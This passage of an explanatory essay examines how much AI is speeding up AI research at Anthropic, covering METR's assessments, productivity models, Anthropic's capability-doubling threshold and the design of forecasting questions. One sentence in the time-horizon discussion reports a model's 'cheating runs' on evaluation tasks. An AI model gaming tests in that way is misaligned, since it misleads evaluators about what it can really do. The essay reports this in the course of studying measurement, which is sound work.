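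The first figure is a share, so it doesn't measure total output. If Claude writes 80% of the code, total output could be unchanged, with Claude writing code that people used to write, or five times as high, with people writing as much as before. Neither total would show how much faster research is going.

METR (2026) worked out what the eightfold rise in code would imply. In one of its models, known as Cobb–Douglas, a researcher's output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to a power equal to its original share of the researcher's time. If coding took half the time, output rises by a factor of

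8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This assumes that each line is as useful as before. In the GitHub study, lines of code rose far more than commits, and commits rose more than releases. If half of Anthropic's new code were padding, the useful code would have risen fourfold and the researcher's output only twofold.

A faster researcher still has to wait for computing power to run experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic improvement rises with the square root of labour. When the two models are combined, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the labour and 1.7 times the pace of algorithmic improvement. Progress in overall capabilities would speed up by less, since it also depends on how much computing power goes into training. The calculation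 leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding, so the true effect could be larger.

Anthropic staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls in October, those using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. METR's *Featured Research* reports a lower median, 1.4 to 2 times, among 349 technical workers outside Anthropic who estimated the change in the value of their work, and adds that even this may be too high. METR (2026) explains that speed can rise more than value because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before.

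METR has also tried to measure research by its results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 on each 1% reduction in training time. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. Volunteers had already optimised this code heavily, so further gains were hard to find. Still, a reduction in training time is much closer to what a laboratory wants than a count of merged lines is.

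### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that comes close to measuring an outcome. According to Cotra, the company meets it when overall capabilities improve, or are expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI and not to computing power or other inputs. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. In August 2026, it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

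Later evidence has weakened that claim. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its best estimate was that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

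On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate. If the pace rose only 1.3-fold, AI's 80% share of the increase would be about a quarter of the old rate.

The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic builds from benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends on which models the index includes. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 before METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released.

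The cause is in dispute too. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the rise. METR's exclusion of training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had since become the main cause.

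Outsiders cannot check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. METR's access is still better than relying on a company's own figures. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way its questions were framed.

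Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She also works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much labour it requires. For capabilities to improve twice as fast, she reasons, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times the labour. She raises this to roughly ten times because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Her figure is close to what staff reported in the polls, but it is based on METR's estimate, so it doesn't independently confirm that estimate.

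Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed that threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### What a forecasting question settles

Anthropic's threshold shows why forecasting questions are hard to write. Whoever writes one has to choose the index, the earlier period for comparison and the models to include, and decide whether an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 counts as a doubling. Unless these choices are made in advance, two people could look at the same events and disagree about whose forecast was right, much as officials could claim that almost any activity serves Australia's vague outcome statements.

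Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has a long-running question on when developers will announce the first "weakly general AI". The question is about a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person by conversation
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- match the top quarter of candidates in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
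- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

These conditions are proxies for general ability. A developer could meet them by training a system for the four tests, without building anything that can learn an ordinary job. A system could also do most office work while the question stays open because nobody has tested it on the video game under the required conditions. Forecasters who give a date are therefore partly predicting which tests people will run.

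A forecasting question based on time horizons would have the same weakness. Suppose forecasters had to predict when METR would first measure a horizon of 100 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have met that condition in June 2026 if cheating runs counted as successes, but would have fallen far short under METR's usual rule. If METR never adds enough long tasks, the question might stay open for years after AI systems can do tasks that long.

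Asking several questions about the same event would make forecasts less dependent on any one criterion. A forecaster interested in software work could ask about both time horizons and the share of AI patches that maintainers would merge. Diverging forecasts would show that people expect the gap between the two measures to grow.

### Forecasts that were too low

Experts have also expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

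Extending the old trend would have produced the same error. Over 18 months, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about sixfold, while one that doubles every three and a half months grows about 35-fold. Specialists were also surprised. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

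A time horizon can understate what AI can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a member of METR's staff, describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than one would expect from the agents' measured time horizons. Both tasks were very precisely specified, and an agent can keep testing its work on them against a known standard, so they are weak evidence about messier projects of the same length.

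A forecaster can predict test scores too low and also read too much into them, and these errors can offset each other. Suppose a forecaster predicts a time horizon one-sixth as long as the one METR later measures, and assumes that real tasks are no harder than test tasks, when AI can manage only real tasks one-eighth as long. The forecast for real work is then only a third too high. If the forecaster corrects only the first error, the forecast becomes eight times the true length.

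A record of benchmark forecasts can reveal only the first error. Checking for the second requires repeated measurements of real work, such as the success rates that OpenAI and Google have begun to publish, and each measurement must define success the same way.
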